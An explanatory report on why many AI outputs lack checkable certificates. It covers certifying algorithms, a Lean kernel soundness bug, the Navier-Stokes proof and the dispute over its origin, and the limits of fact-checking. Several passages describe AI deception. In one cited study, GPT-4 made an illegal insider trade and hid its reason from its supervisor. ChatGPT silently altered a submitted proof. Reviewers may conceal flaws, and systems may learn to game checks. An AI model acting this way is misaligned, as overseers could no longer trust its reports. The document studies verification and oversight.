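# AI outputs that a trusted checker cannot certify

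## Certificates, checkers and specifications

In computer science, a certificate is evidence that comes with an answer and lets someone confirm it with little work, without trusting its source. Formal proofs are the standard example, since a small program can check such a proof step by step. AI systems now write formal proofs of hard theorems, but they also write market reports, medical advice, forecasts and plans, and propose drugs, materials and machine parts. For nearly all of these other outputs, no comparable evidence exists, and people still have to decide what to do with them.

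The producer is the AI system, or the person operating it, that supplies an output, and the user is whoever must decide whether to trust that output. The checker is a procedure that accepts or rejects the output, and the user has reasons to trust it that do not depend on the producer. A specification defines which outputs are acceptable, precisely enough for a checker to apply. A certificate is evidence that the producer supplies with an output and that lets the checker establish a stated property with far less effort than redoing the work.

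Some answers take as much work to check as to produce. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* contrasts a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but moments to check, with the sum of two 900-digit numbers, where checking the answer amounts to adding the numbers again.

### A worked example

Suppose a user wants two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. Finding them by trying each prime number in order as a divisor would take more than ten million divisions. A producer answers with 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. The user can confirm this answer with one long multiplication, which takes 108 single-digit products and some addition. The check is valid even if the producer is unreliable or guessed. Here the request is the specification, multiplication is the checker, and the pair of numbers is both the output and its certificate.

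Multiplying the two factors checks only what the specification asks for, which is that their product equals the original number. It does not show that the factors are prime, so if a user needs primes but specifies only factors, the checker will accept 4 × 15 for 60. If the producer instead claims that the number has no factors other than 1 and itself, there is nothing to multiply, and the claim needs a different kind of evidence.

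*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) studies programs that supply evidence with every answer. Such a program takes an input *x* and returns an output *y* with a witness *w*, also called a certificate. The checker accepts (*x*, *y*, *w*) only if *w* proves that *y* is the right output for *x*.

One example is the problem of deciding whether the points of a network can be painted in two colors so that every link joins points of different colors. An ordinary program outputs only yes or no, and the user cannot tell whether a bug produced the answer. A certifying program supports a "yes" with such a coloring and a "no" with a closed loop containing an odd number of links. Colors have to alternate around the loop, so with an odd number of links the starting point would need both colors. The user has to follow only that short argument and does not need the harder theorem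 that every network that cannot be colored this way contains such a loop.

McConnell and colleagues counted more than a hundred certifying algorithms. They also proved that any deterministic program has a weak kind of certifying version, in which the witness shows that either the input was invalid or the output is correct, but not which. The construction requires a specification and a formal proof that the program meets it, so it helps only where both already exist.

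### Soundness, completeness and the trusted base

A checker is sound if it never accepts a bad output. In the lecture slides *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn writes that if *y* is the wrong answer for *x*, no witness *w* should pass the check. This requirement is strong because it covers witnesses that a hostile or very capable producer might construct on purpose, as well as ones that turn up by accident.

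This kind of soundness lets people run code from strangers. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes a scheme in which the recipient of a program publishes a safety policy and the sender attaches a proof that the machine code obeys it. The recipient then checks the proof with a fast validator. If someone tampers with both the code and the proof in transit and the package still passes, the altered code also obeys the policy.

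Completeness, the counterpart to soundness, means that every acceptable output has some certificate that the checker will accept. Soundness alone is not enough, because a checker that rejects every output is sound but useless. Failures of completeness are less dangerous than failures of soundness, but they can lead users to discard correct answers. As McConnell and colleagues note, a rejection may mean that only the certificate was faulty. A rejection therefore shows that the producer has not proved the output acceptable, which is weaker than showing that the output is wrong.

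The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a checker's acceptance to be reliable. In Necula's scheme, it consists of the validator and the safety policy, not the far more complicated machinery that finds the proof. Lean, a programming language and proof checker that many mathematicians use, has the same design. According to its manual, a minimal kernel only checks proofs. The kernel checks the results of all the elaborate tools that help people and AI systems find proofs, so a bug in those tools cannot make Lean accept a false theorem.

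A small trusted base can still contain errors. Lean's release note of July 28, 2026 reports a kernel bug that Ramana Kumar discovered. The kernel did not check certain parameters that a definition declares but never uses, so a malicious program could obtain a proof of any statement. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not share this bug but had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* adds that a bogus proof about the Collatz conjecture, a famous question in arithmetic, passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda. The bug was in the implementation, not in Lean's underlying logic. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught it, and the developers have fixed it. The episode weakens the assumption that two independent checkers will not fail on the same input, because a producer can look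 for an input that defeats both.

The specification is also part of the trusted base. For high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI", the Lean manual recommends that users write the theorem statement themselves in a trusted environment. A tool then builds the submitted proof in isolation and confirms that it proves that exact statement. If the statement is wrong, passing this check does not establish what the user meant to prove. The post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (April 2026) describes two bugs found by testing a verified data-compression program with many unusual inputs. Neither bug was in the proofs. One could make the program stop responding, which the specification did not rule out. The other was in the runtime, the layer of C++ code on which every Lean program runs.

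### Explanations, scores, tests and records

Several other things that accompany outputs look like certificates and do less.

An explanation gives a reader reasons to believe an output, but usually no checker exists to verify that the reasons are good. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that a theorem can be certified even when the explanation offered for it is wrong. They wrote a wrong proof of the true statement that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factors the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is incorrect because at *x* = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid Lean proof but replaced the false factorization with the true one without saying so. Lean's acceptance showed that the theorem was true, but the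 argument they had submitted was still wrong.

A confidence score is a number, such as 97 percent, that the producer attaches to its answer. The score also comes from the producer, so it needs the same kind of trust as the answer. Accepting every high-scoring answer is not a sound check, because a wrong answer can have a high score. Scores are still informative when they have matched a system's accuracy in the past. If 97 of every 100 answers with a score of 97 percent have been right, a user can plan for the error rate but cannot tell from the score which three are wrong.

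A test result shows how a program behaved on particular inputs. Testers need to know the right answers in advance, and they can seldom know them for every input, so testing misses some bugs, such as the one in Intel's Pentium processor that McConnell and colleagues cite. Good test suites are still very useful. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* points out that with ample coverage they replace the tedious reading of code with a quick check. But a passed test certifies a much narrower specification, that the program gives these outputs on these inputs. Its correctness on all inputs has to be inferred, and that inference is weak if the producer has seen the tests.

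A provenance record documents where an output came from, for example through a digital signature, a log of prompts or a list of training data. A program can check a signature rigorously, but the check only establishes who signed. Necula considered signatures as a way to vouch for code and judged them weak because they rest on "personal authority", and trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act in bad faith.

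### The Navier–Stokes result and the dispute over its origin

An AI result announced in September 2026 came with one claim that anyone can check by machine and another that nobody can. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the best-known questions in mathematics was whether they allow a smooth flow to "blow up", reaching unbounded speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that they do. In the proof, a fluid that starts at rest under a smooth outside force develops a singularity while its energy stays finite. This establishes statements C and D, two of the outcomes in the Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the problem. About 10,000 AI agents working together found the argument in 88 hours, and translating it into Lean and verifying it took another 17.

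Those agents sent 2.7 million messages on the way to the proof. A reader who wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore them, because OpenAI published the Lean files. Anyone can run the check without taking the company's word, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* observed. Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" correctness, and the remaining doubt is about the trusted base.

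The certificate covers the theorem but not the paper that OpenAI released for human readers. Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the Lean proof and found differences. In one lemma, the paper controls a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean result needs five. A later estimate involving the fluid's pressure has a different form in Lean and is proved by a substantially different argument. The researchers do not claim that the paper is mistaken, but they conclude that it needs ordinary peer review because Lean checked a different argument for the same theorem.

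How OpenAI arrived at its method is a separate matter. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. By August 15 they had blow-up results that used a smooth external force. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the underlying approach, and Buckmaster said almost nobody else was pursuing it. In Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, Buckmaster says he heard in early September that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted the same method. He had also been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and says he got no answer when he asked whether the model had trained on them. He added that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and that he was accusing no one.

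OpenAI agrees that rumors prompted its effort, and says it later realized the rumors were about this pair. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before its release. At first it said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that a day later the company told *The New York Times* it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system.

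No file exists that a stranger could run to decide between these accounts, and it is hard to see what such a file would contain. A specification would have to define "taking up the method", which might require only hearing that someone has succeeded with a forced flow, or might require the drafts themselves to enter the training data. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the two approaches appear to be different, which Buckmaster disputes, according to Live Science. The evidence would have to include everything that went into the model and everything that the people steering it had heard, with some assurance that nothing was missing. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts, but even an accurate provenance record of this kind leaves other routes of influence open. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation, which might make one account much more probable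 than the other, but its readers would still have to rely on the investigators.

### The kinds of output at issue

Most of what people ask of AI systems is more like settling a dispute than proving a theorem. Open-ended text, such as reports, summaries, essays and legal memos, has many acceptable versions, and no formal rule identifies them. Only data can confirm empirical claims; *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* mentions a novel diet, which takes seconds to propose and years to test. Physical designs for molecules, materials or machines have to work once someone makes them. Research judgments are opinions about which questions deserve effort, or about whether an argument succeeds when no experiment could settle it. Forecasts concern future events, and strategic advice adds a recommendation about what to do in the meantime. The results of plans that act on the physical or social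 world, such as running a factory line or negotiating a contract, depend on how equipment and other people respond.

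## Why an output can lack a certificate

A market report and a new diet are both hard to check, but for different reasons. The report may contain more statements than anyone has time to look up, while the diet needs years to show its effects. Hiring more checkers would help with the report but not much with the diet. Five causes cover most cases: people do not agree on a standard, the checker lacks context, checking takes too much work, the evidence does not exist yet, or something rewards the producer for passing the check whether or not the output is right.

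### Five causes

Suppose two sisters ask an AI system for a eulogy for their father. One wants his jokes in it, and the other finds jokes at a funeral unbearable. A program can check that the text has his birthday right and takes under five minutes to read. But no checker can accept or reject the eulogy as a whole, because the sisters have no common specification, and asking more relatives would only add more opinions. If the sisters agreed on a rule, such as including one story from each of them, a checker could apply it, but a dull eulogy might still pass.

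When a request is ambiguous, a standard for the output exists, but the checker does not have it. A manager who asks for "a list of our customers sorted by date" knows whether this means the date of the first purchase or of the latest. A checker that has only the request has no grounds for rejecting either list. Once the manager specifies the date, a few lines of code can check the list. *Benchmarking Real Work* similarly distinguishes tasks whose goal is unclear from tasks whose goal is clear but whose success is hard to check.

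Fact-checking a long essay is difficult mostly because of the time it takes. The standard is clear, since every factual statement should be true, and much of the evidence is already in libraries and databases. But if the essay makes 200 factual statements and each takes ten minutes to look up, the check takes more than 33 hours, while a language model can write the essay in a minute or two. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* cites Brandolini's law, the adage that refuting nonsense takes ten times the energy of producing it. Links to sources help only in part. Clicking on a link exposes an invented address, which is why *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) counts web search among the easy cases, but the reader still has to read the page to find out whether it supports the statement.

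The essay on verifier's law gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli. Delay is the main obstacle to checking it, because evidence about its long-term effects does not exist when the diet is first proposed. A research team with unlimited money could recruit more participants to get a more precise estimate, but it would still have to wait for them to age. It could measure something that changes sooner, such as cholesterol, but that would not show the long-term effects directly.

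A checker can also work well until someone starts selecting outputs because they pass it. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and one in 1,000 wrong answers. If a producer is right half the time and submits one answer per question, about 999 of every 1,000 accepted answers are right. On a much harder question, the producer might be right only once in 100,000 attempts and keep trying until an answer passes. That answer is about 100 times more likely to be wrong than right, even though the checker hasn't changed and nobody has tried to deceive it.

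Training strengthens this effect because it makes whatever passed more likely next time, including errors that the checker missed. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people turn it into a target. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which GPT-4 acted as a stock trader in a simulation. The model made an illegal insider trade and then hid its real reason from its supervisor, although nobody had told it to deceive. A supervisor who checked only the stated reasons could have approved the trade. A fully sound checker would withstand such pressure because it would never pass a wrong answer, however long the producer searched.

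### When causes combine

Many outputs have several of these problems at once. For example, a report that advises a town to build a flood wall makes hundreds of factual statements about rainfall and construction costs. The AI system that wrote it may not know that the council has promised to keep the riverside park. Whether the wall is high enough depends on the storms of the next 30 years, and residents disagree about how much of their view they would give up for safety. If the AI company trained the system on readers' ratings, the system may also have learned to write reports that convince readers whether or not the reports are right.

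If labor and computing were free, the town could check every statement about past rainfall. But it would still need someone at the council to mention the promise about the park, it would still have to wait for the storms, and its residents would still disagree. Extra computing could also increase the pressure on readers, because a producer with more of it can try more versions of the report on them.

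### Conditions for easy checking

The essay on verifier's law approaches the subject from the side of training. Its "law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and it lists five conditions:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- The result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
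- Solutions to the same problem are easy to rank from better to worse.

One problem that meets all five is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that guesses and checks on a large scale, has worked on problems like this.

A user who has to decide whether to trust a single output needs a somewhat different list of conditions. Someone who receives two factors of a large number doesn't need a ranking and can wait longer than a few seconds. But the condition about tracking quality is too weak for this user, because it requires only a close match overall, which is less than soundness. A checker that wrongly accepts one in 1,000 wrong answers tracks quality closely on ordinary answers, yet repeated attempts can still fill the set of answers it accepts with errors.

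Preparation can bring some tasks closer to these conditions. Once someone has worked out the answer key for a math competition, grading each further answer takes almost no work. Preparation helps less with the essay's other example, a request to name a Dutch soccer player. A list of famous players settles many answers, but a checker still has to look up the obscure names. Preparation reduces the work of checking, but it doesn't resolve disagreement over what counts as good.

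### A ceiling on reliability

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives a mathematical account of why some tasks resist verification. In this account a prompt *X* comes with a target output *Y*, the reference answer for that prompt. The entropy *H*(*Y*) measures in bits how uncertain the target is before anyone sees the prompt, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The mutual information *I*(*X*;*Y*) is the number of those bits that the prompt supplies. The reliability ceiling is the ratio of the two:

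*R*\* = *I*(*X*;*Y*) / *H*(*Y*)

A model that works only from the prompt cannot produce an output with more information about the target than the prompt contains. This holds for a model of any size or design.

The remaining uncertainty comes from context that is not in the prompt. Majumdar splits it into a resolvable gap δᵣ, which someone could close by supplying a codebase or a user's preferred style, and a subjective gap δᵤ, which nobody can close because the right output depends on the reader:

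1 − *R*\* = δᵣ + δᵤ

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely targets, so that *H*(*Y*) is 10 bits. The prompt supplies 6 bits, which leaves 16 candidates and gives a ceiling of 6/10, or 0.6. Further context supplies 3 more bits, which leaves two candidates and raises the ceiling to 0.9. The last bit depends on who is reading. The resolvable gap is therefore 0.3, and the subjective gap is 0.1.

Majumdar calls a task fully verifiable if both gaps are zero, as in arithmetic or code with a complete specification. A task is "ideally verifiable" if context could close the whole gap, as with a medical diagnosis that needs more tests. It is unverifiable if any subjective gap remains, as in creative writing and open-ended advice. Majumdar compares the missing context to a certificate, because a checker that has it can confirm the output. The comparison is loose, because a checker can test a certificate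 from an untrusted producer but usually has to trust the context it is given. If the producer reports that the manager meant the latest purchase, the checker cannot confirm this without asking the manager.

Even when the ceiling on how well a model can predict one particular target is low, a checker may still be able to recognize an acceptable output. Suppose half of all prompts ask for any even number from 1 to 1,024, half ask for any odd one, and the target is whichever suitable number the user thought of. The target has 10 bits of entropy and the prompt supplies one of them, so *R*\* is only 0.1. Yet anyone can write an acceptable answer, and a checker needs to look only at the last digit.

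Majumdar deals with this problem for code by grouping programs that pass the same tests and counting each group as one output. If all even numbers likewise count as one output, and all odd numbers as another, the ceiling in the example rises to 1. But someone has to decide which outputs count as the same, and that decision is itself a specification. *R*\* therefore cannot show whether a task has a specification, because its value depends on having one.

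Majumdar also argues that when the subjective gap is above zero, no fixed checker that sees only the prompt and the output can be right every time. This is true of the eulogy, because the sisters disagree and a checker gives only one verdict. The argument fails in the number example if the user's whim counts as subjective, because the subjective gap is then 0.9 and the check is still perfect. A checker can cope with many acceptable outputs. The real obstacle, as Majumdar notes in a comment on the argument, arises when the acceptable outputs depend on who is judging.

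Evidence for the ceiling is indirect because nobody can observe *R*\*. Majumdar found that on most writing benchmarks the best models' scores have bunched together well below the maximum, while on math benchmarks with the same bunching the top scores are nearly perfect. Subjective disagreement could explain the low writing scores, but so could poor grading.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

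Many plans for relying on AI assume that people can judge work they could not do themselves. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI alignment researcher Jan Leike defends this view with the example of a smartphone, which is much easier to choose than to build. Leike accepts that cryptography offers exceptions, since encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, but says the question is whether the principle fails for tasks people care about. However, a buyer in a shop can judge a phone's screen but not whether its battery will catch fire in two years, so the example covers only some of what buyers care about.

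Complexity theory supports the optimistic view less than it seems to. NP is, roughly, the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems take far longer to solve than to check. But NP includes only problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check, so it doesn't show how common such problems are.

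Checking an output can also be harder than producing one. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether it halts. The two tasks are not quite parallel, because the programmer chooses the program while the checker must handle any program. If both face the same yes-or-no question, checking need not be harder than answering, since the checker can ignore the evidence and work out the answer.

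Optimists add that a client rarely has to judge borderline cases. A carpenter who needs a plank at least two meters long can see that a three-meter plank will do, and can send back any plank so close to two meters that only a precise instrument could tell whether it is long enough. Similarly, a client who wants a program that halts can refuse any program that does not obviously halt. This policy gives up completeness, because it rejects some programs that do halt, but the loss is small if the producer can easily supply one that obviously halts.

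The policy is less safe against an adversary. A hostile programmer will submit a program that looks obviously fine but has a flaw hidden somewhere in a million lines, so the reviewer has to search all of them. A flaw is easy to confirm once someone points it out, because the reviewer can try the attack, and a working attack is a certificate that the flaw exists. Optimists therefore suggest that other AI systems can point out the flaws. But the client wants to know that no flaws remain. When an AI reviewer stops reporting flaws, it may have found them all, or it may have missed or concealed some.

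Past experience is weak evidence about how easy outputs are to check, because people seldom notice the subtlest errors. Researchers could learn more by planting flaws in software and timing how long experts take to confirm them after a hint. People have long disagreed about whether questions usually have easily verifiable answers, and a commenter on the post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* found it "pretty funny" that so many smart people do. Both sides have good examples, but those who think verification is usually easy mostly cite cases where the producer has no reason to deceive or a single demonstration can settle the claim.

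### The economics of human checking

Catalini and colleagues ask what happens to an economy in which machine work gets cheaper and human checking does not. In their model, the cost of automating a task is its complexity divided by the product of computing power and accumulated knowledge. The cost of verifying it is

*c* = *w* × *t* / *S*

where *w* is an expert's wage, *t* is the time until an error would come to light, and *S* is the expert's stock of experience. Firms automate a task when a machine costs less than the human wage. They can afford to verify it when *c* is below a budget *B*. Tasks that are cheap to automate and affordable to verify form a "Safe Industrial Zone", and those that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify form a "Runaway Risk Zone". The other two zones contain tasks that are still too expensive to automate, whether or not people can afford to verify them.

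Suppose the wage is 50, experience is 10 and the budget is 200, in arbitrary units. A firm can then afford to verify any task whose errors come to light within 40 days. Doubling computing power halves the cost of automating every task but does not change the 40-day limit. Doubling experience would extend the limit to 80 days if wages stayed the same. If experts with that much experience earned three times the wage, the limit would instead fall to about 27 days.

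Much of this result follows from how the economists set up the model. Computing power enters the cost of automation but not the cost of verification. They also count a check as verification only while it resists measurement, so once someone turns it into a unit test, it counts as ordinary execution. Verification therefore stays expensive partly by definition. The simplified version of the model also takes wages, budgets and the growth of computing power as given.

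The model treats delay as an expense, on the grounds that an expert remains responsible for an output until the truth is known. This may describe an investor or an insurer well. But the model also implies that any task can be verified with enough money, and no amount of money would let anyone observe the diet's long-term effects by next week.

The model makes two further assumptions about who does the checking. The first is that experience grows through practice and otherwise fades, so firms that automate junior work will later have fewer experts able to check the machines. The second is that there is a large penalty when AI checks AI, because the two systems may share blind spots. Shared blind spots are a real danger, but the economists assume the size of the penalty rather than measure it.

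*LLM verification* (2025) raises the opposite possibility, that language models may improve more as referees than as authors, which would make good work easier to recognize. It predicts that checking will take little effort where human judgment settles the matter, but will still take a lot where the answer depends on what happens in the world. An AI system could not make a diet trial end sooner, but one that looks up sources could plausibly cut the time to check the essay's 200 statements from 33 hours to minutes. Its errors would then need checking too.

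### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

If easy checking makes training easier, AI systems should improve fastest on tasks with reliable checks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They note that most attempts to measure whether AI can automate AI research use tasks whose success is easy to verify. When they first tested leading AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced.

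AI has progressed very fast on verifiable tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI systems would complete, about half the time, some software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, if the tasks were fairly difficult but easy to verify and needed few new ideas. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates implied tasks 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. This fits the idea of a chasm between tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are hard to check, but the evidence is indirect because company work differs from benchmarks in many ways besides being harder to check.

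Rejected papers are also a coarse measure of ability. In *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, 12 models from a three-year span tried to reproduce the same piece of research. Finer measurement showed a steady trend, visible years earlier, in what could otherwise look like a sudden jump in the later models' ability. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that a pass-or-fail check would have had nothing to grade. AI systems may therefore be getting better at open-ended research while their papers still fail review. A single round of rejections shows that a gap exists but not that it is growing, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test regularly with newer models.

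## Open-ended text without a formal specification

Suppose a food bank is thinking of renting a warehouse, and its director asks an AI system for a one-page briefing. The briefing makes ten claims and cites a source for each:

1. The warehouse has 1,200 square meters of floor space.
2. The food bank's present building has 700.
3. The rent would be $9,000 a month.
4. Similar warehouses nearby rent for $10,000 to $12,000.
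5. The owner replaced the roof in 2022.
6. The building passed its latest fire inspection.
7. It has a cold room.
8. Two trucks can unload at the same time.
9. The lease would run for five years.
10. The food bank's main supplier is six miles away by road.

All ten claims in the briefing are true, and each source supports its claim. But the briefing doesn't mention that in March the city will begin a two-year closure of the only bridge trucks can use to reach the warehouse. The city has posted a notice of the closure on its website.

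A checker could reject a briefing only if it broke a rule in a specification. The rules would have to cover truth, relevance, omission, emphasis and fitness for the reader, all of which are hard to state exactly.

### What the rules would have to cover

The fourth claim is ambiguous, so even its truth, which seems the easiest property to specify, is a problem. "Similar" might refer to size or condition, and the rents might come from advertisements or signed leases. In *SoK*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 121 works related to formal methods for fact-checking and found none that formally specified how to turn a loose statement into a checkable one. Existing tools can replace "it" with the name of the thing, but they do not settle which population, period or measure a statement is about. Professional fact-checkers follow a code of five commitments, four of which govern procedure,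 such as being open about sources, rather than the verdict.

A rule about relevance might require a briefing to include every fact that would change the reader's decision. To apply it, a checker would have to know how the decision depends on each fact, and the director may have asked for the briefing because this was unclear.

Omission is even harder to check, because the rule has to cover everything the text leaves out, and any summary has to leave out most of its source. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) analyzed news with an AI model and sorted the omissions it found into eight types, such as missing background, missing comparisons and missing consequences. It does not give a simple way to tell harmful omissions from harmless ones. Real news simplified complex issues and left out who was to blame more often than misinformation did.

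A text can mislead through order or emphasis even when every statement in it is true. "The roof leaked. The owner replaced the roof" describes a repair, but reversing the sentences suggests that the new roof leaked. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduced a test set of texts that arrange true statements in a misleading order. It also proposed a score that checks the order of events as well as the facts. That score would catch the roof example, but not a briefing that spends three paragraphs on a minor matter and mentions an important one in a footnote.

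Whether a text is adequate depends on who reads it. A page that leaves out a bridge closure could be adequate for a director who drives over the bridge every morning and has seen the sign, but dangerous for a board member from another town who hasn't.

### Unwritten and unwritable specifications

Some specifications are missing only because nobody has written them. If a food bank wants a weekly summary of its stock, someone could decide in an afternoon which items, dates and units to include. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from the formal verification company Galois, argues that many others are missing for a deeper reason.

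The essay contrasts a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, with a web browser. Researchers have already built a formally verified compiler, so verifying GCC, a much larger one, would mostly require money, though a very large amount of it. Nobody could start verifying a browser in the same way, because there is no formal specification of what a browser should do. Galois thinks precise and coherent specifications can be written in only a few areas. In its experience, the most useful specifications are mathematically simple, easy to reason about, clear about where the system ends, widely agreed on and stable when the system changes.

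Its main evidence is the PDF document format, which has a well-maintained standard and many working readers. Users blame the reader when a file won't open, so every reader repairs faulty files, each in a slightly different way. Galois could not say whether most of the files in a large collection of PDFs were good or bad. After several years of work, it had a formal specification that neither matched what real readers do nor defined what they ought to do.

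Galois could not find a precise rule for PDF that people would accept, but this does not prove that nobody could write a specification. Anyone can make a precise rule, for example that a PDF is whatever one particular program opens. The essay also acknowledges that the systems that are easy to specify today became so through half a century of work, so better tools might make other systems easier to specify.

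The warehouse briefing has the same problem, and even with more research, no single rule could specify a good briefing for all readers. The briefing meets an exact specification, "ten true, cited claims on one page", but a better one would have to include what the reader already knows and what the decision depends on. Galois recommends partial specifications, such as test cases, which are useful immediately even though they cover only some situations. Four common checks on text are also useful but partial.

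### Checking claims one at a time

One approach is to split a text into atomic claims, statements too small to divide further, and check each one. A language model splits the text and rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, changing "It has a cold room" to "The warehouse has a cold room", for example. A search tool then collects evidence, and a person or another model decides whether the evidence supports the claim.

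FActScore, a method from 2023, is an early example. Schmidt and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, give its formula, which for a text *y* and a collection of sources *C* is

*f*(*y*) = (claims in *y* that *C* supports) / (all claims in *y*)

The warehouse briefing scores 10/10. Only claims in the text enter the formula, so leaving out the bridge costs nothing.

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a more elaborate version. During calibration, a language model labels each claim supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and only supported claims count as successes. That model also sees a reference answer, which a user with a new question would not have. For new answers, the method scores each claim by how closely a retrieved document matches both the question and the claim in meaning. A close match doesn't show that the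 document supports the claim, since a document about the cold room could also match the claim that there isn't one.

Models split answers into claims well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the answer it came from, and 13 others made sense only in context. People disagree more about whether a split is good. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), three annotators rated splits on five qualities, including clarity and completeness, and all three agreed in 74 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the quality.

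Deciding whether a claim is true is a much bigger source of error. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) recruited PhD-level researchers to check AI-written reports on questions from their own specialties. Each had published a peer-reviewed paper in the area as first author. Some of the claims they checked were hidden tests with known answers. The incorrect ones were made by inserting errors into real sentences, such as reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualifier. The experts knew that their full pay depended on hidden tests, but judged only 60.8 percent of these claims correctly.

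Four out of five hidden claims were unsupported. If the scoring only distinguished supported from unsupported claims, someone who rejected every claim would have scored about 80 percent. Under the same assumption, the experts would have accepted between 24 and 49 percent of the unsupported claims.

They did much better as auditors. Whenever an AI agent disagreed with the current verdict on a claim, it submitted its evidence, and an expert decided which side had the stronger argument. Over four rounds with increasingly capable agents, accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9 percent. This is still far from what a formal checker provides. If errors were independent, an auditor with that accuracy would get all ten verdicts right on a ten-claim text only 39 percent of the time. Most facts about a warehouse are easier to check than the claims in the study, so the director could expect better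 odds.

### Checking that sources support their sentences

A narrower check tests only whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. The checker opens the source, finds the relevant passage and decides whether the sentence follows from it. Invented sources, which have turned up in research papers and court filings, fail at the first step, but the warehouse briefing passes all ten times.

Huang and colleagues argue that citation checks are not enough for research reports. Some claims have no citation, often because the writer combined several documents to reach them. A source can also support a sentence but be outdated, disputed or selected because it agrees with the writer. They still used citation checks to choose the true claims for their hidden test, but only for narrow claims such as a specific statistic. A language model checked each claim against its source, and a person then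 confirmed the result. The experts later reconfirmed the quality of the hidden claims, so the check seems reasonable for that limited purpose.

A conclusion can also be wrong when all the citations supporting it are accurate. Qian and Ge (2026), in *From Output Quality to Auditability*, give an invented example of an AI agent that reports a score of 58.1 on a math test, compared with 52.3 for an older method. Both numbers match the logs, but the two methods were run on different versions of the test, so the 5.8-point difference doesn't show that the new method is better. A reviewer who reruns the new method will get 58.1 again and miss the mistake. In the example, comparing the two configuration files would reveal the mistake in about three seconds, while a full rerun would take 40 minutes of computing.

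Qian and Ge propose that producers link every claim to its evidence and to the claims it depends on, so that reviewers can find such comparisons quickly. The warehouse briefing could easily include these links. But the producer also makes the links, and Qian and Ge warn that systems can learn to produce work that looks easy to audit without being more truthful. They recommend that auditors state in advance what property they are testing, what evidence they will admit and how much risk they will tolerate. Two auditors who disagree can then see whether they differ on the facts or on the standard.

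### Scoring against an expert's rubric

A rubric is a list of things that a good output should contain or do. An expert writes the list, gives each item a weight and marks the mandatory items. A person or a language model then checks the output against each item and adds up the weights of the items it meets.

For the warehouse, an expert in commercial property might ask for the floor space, rent relative to the market, building condition, safety record, loading facilities, lease length and distance to suppliers. The briefing covers all of these and gets full marks. An item on planned road closures would reveal that the briefing omits the bridge, but the expert has to think of adding it. That item wouldn't help at the next warehouse if the decisive fact there is, for example, that a neighbor is suing over truck noise.

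Rubric scores can also differ from overall preferences. AA-Briefcase, a test of AI systems on knowledge work, scores them both by written requirements and by head-to-head comparison. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 met the written requirements more often than Claude Opus 5.5, but Opus scored slightly higher in the comparisons, 1,800 points to 1,785. The scores alone don't show whether the requirements left out something valuable or the comparisons rewarded something unimportant.

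### Asking a language model to judge

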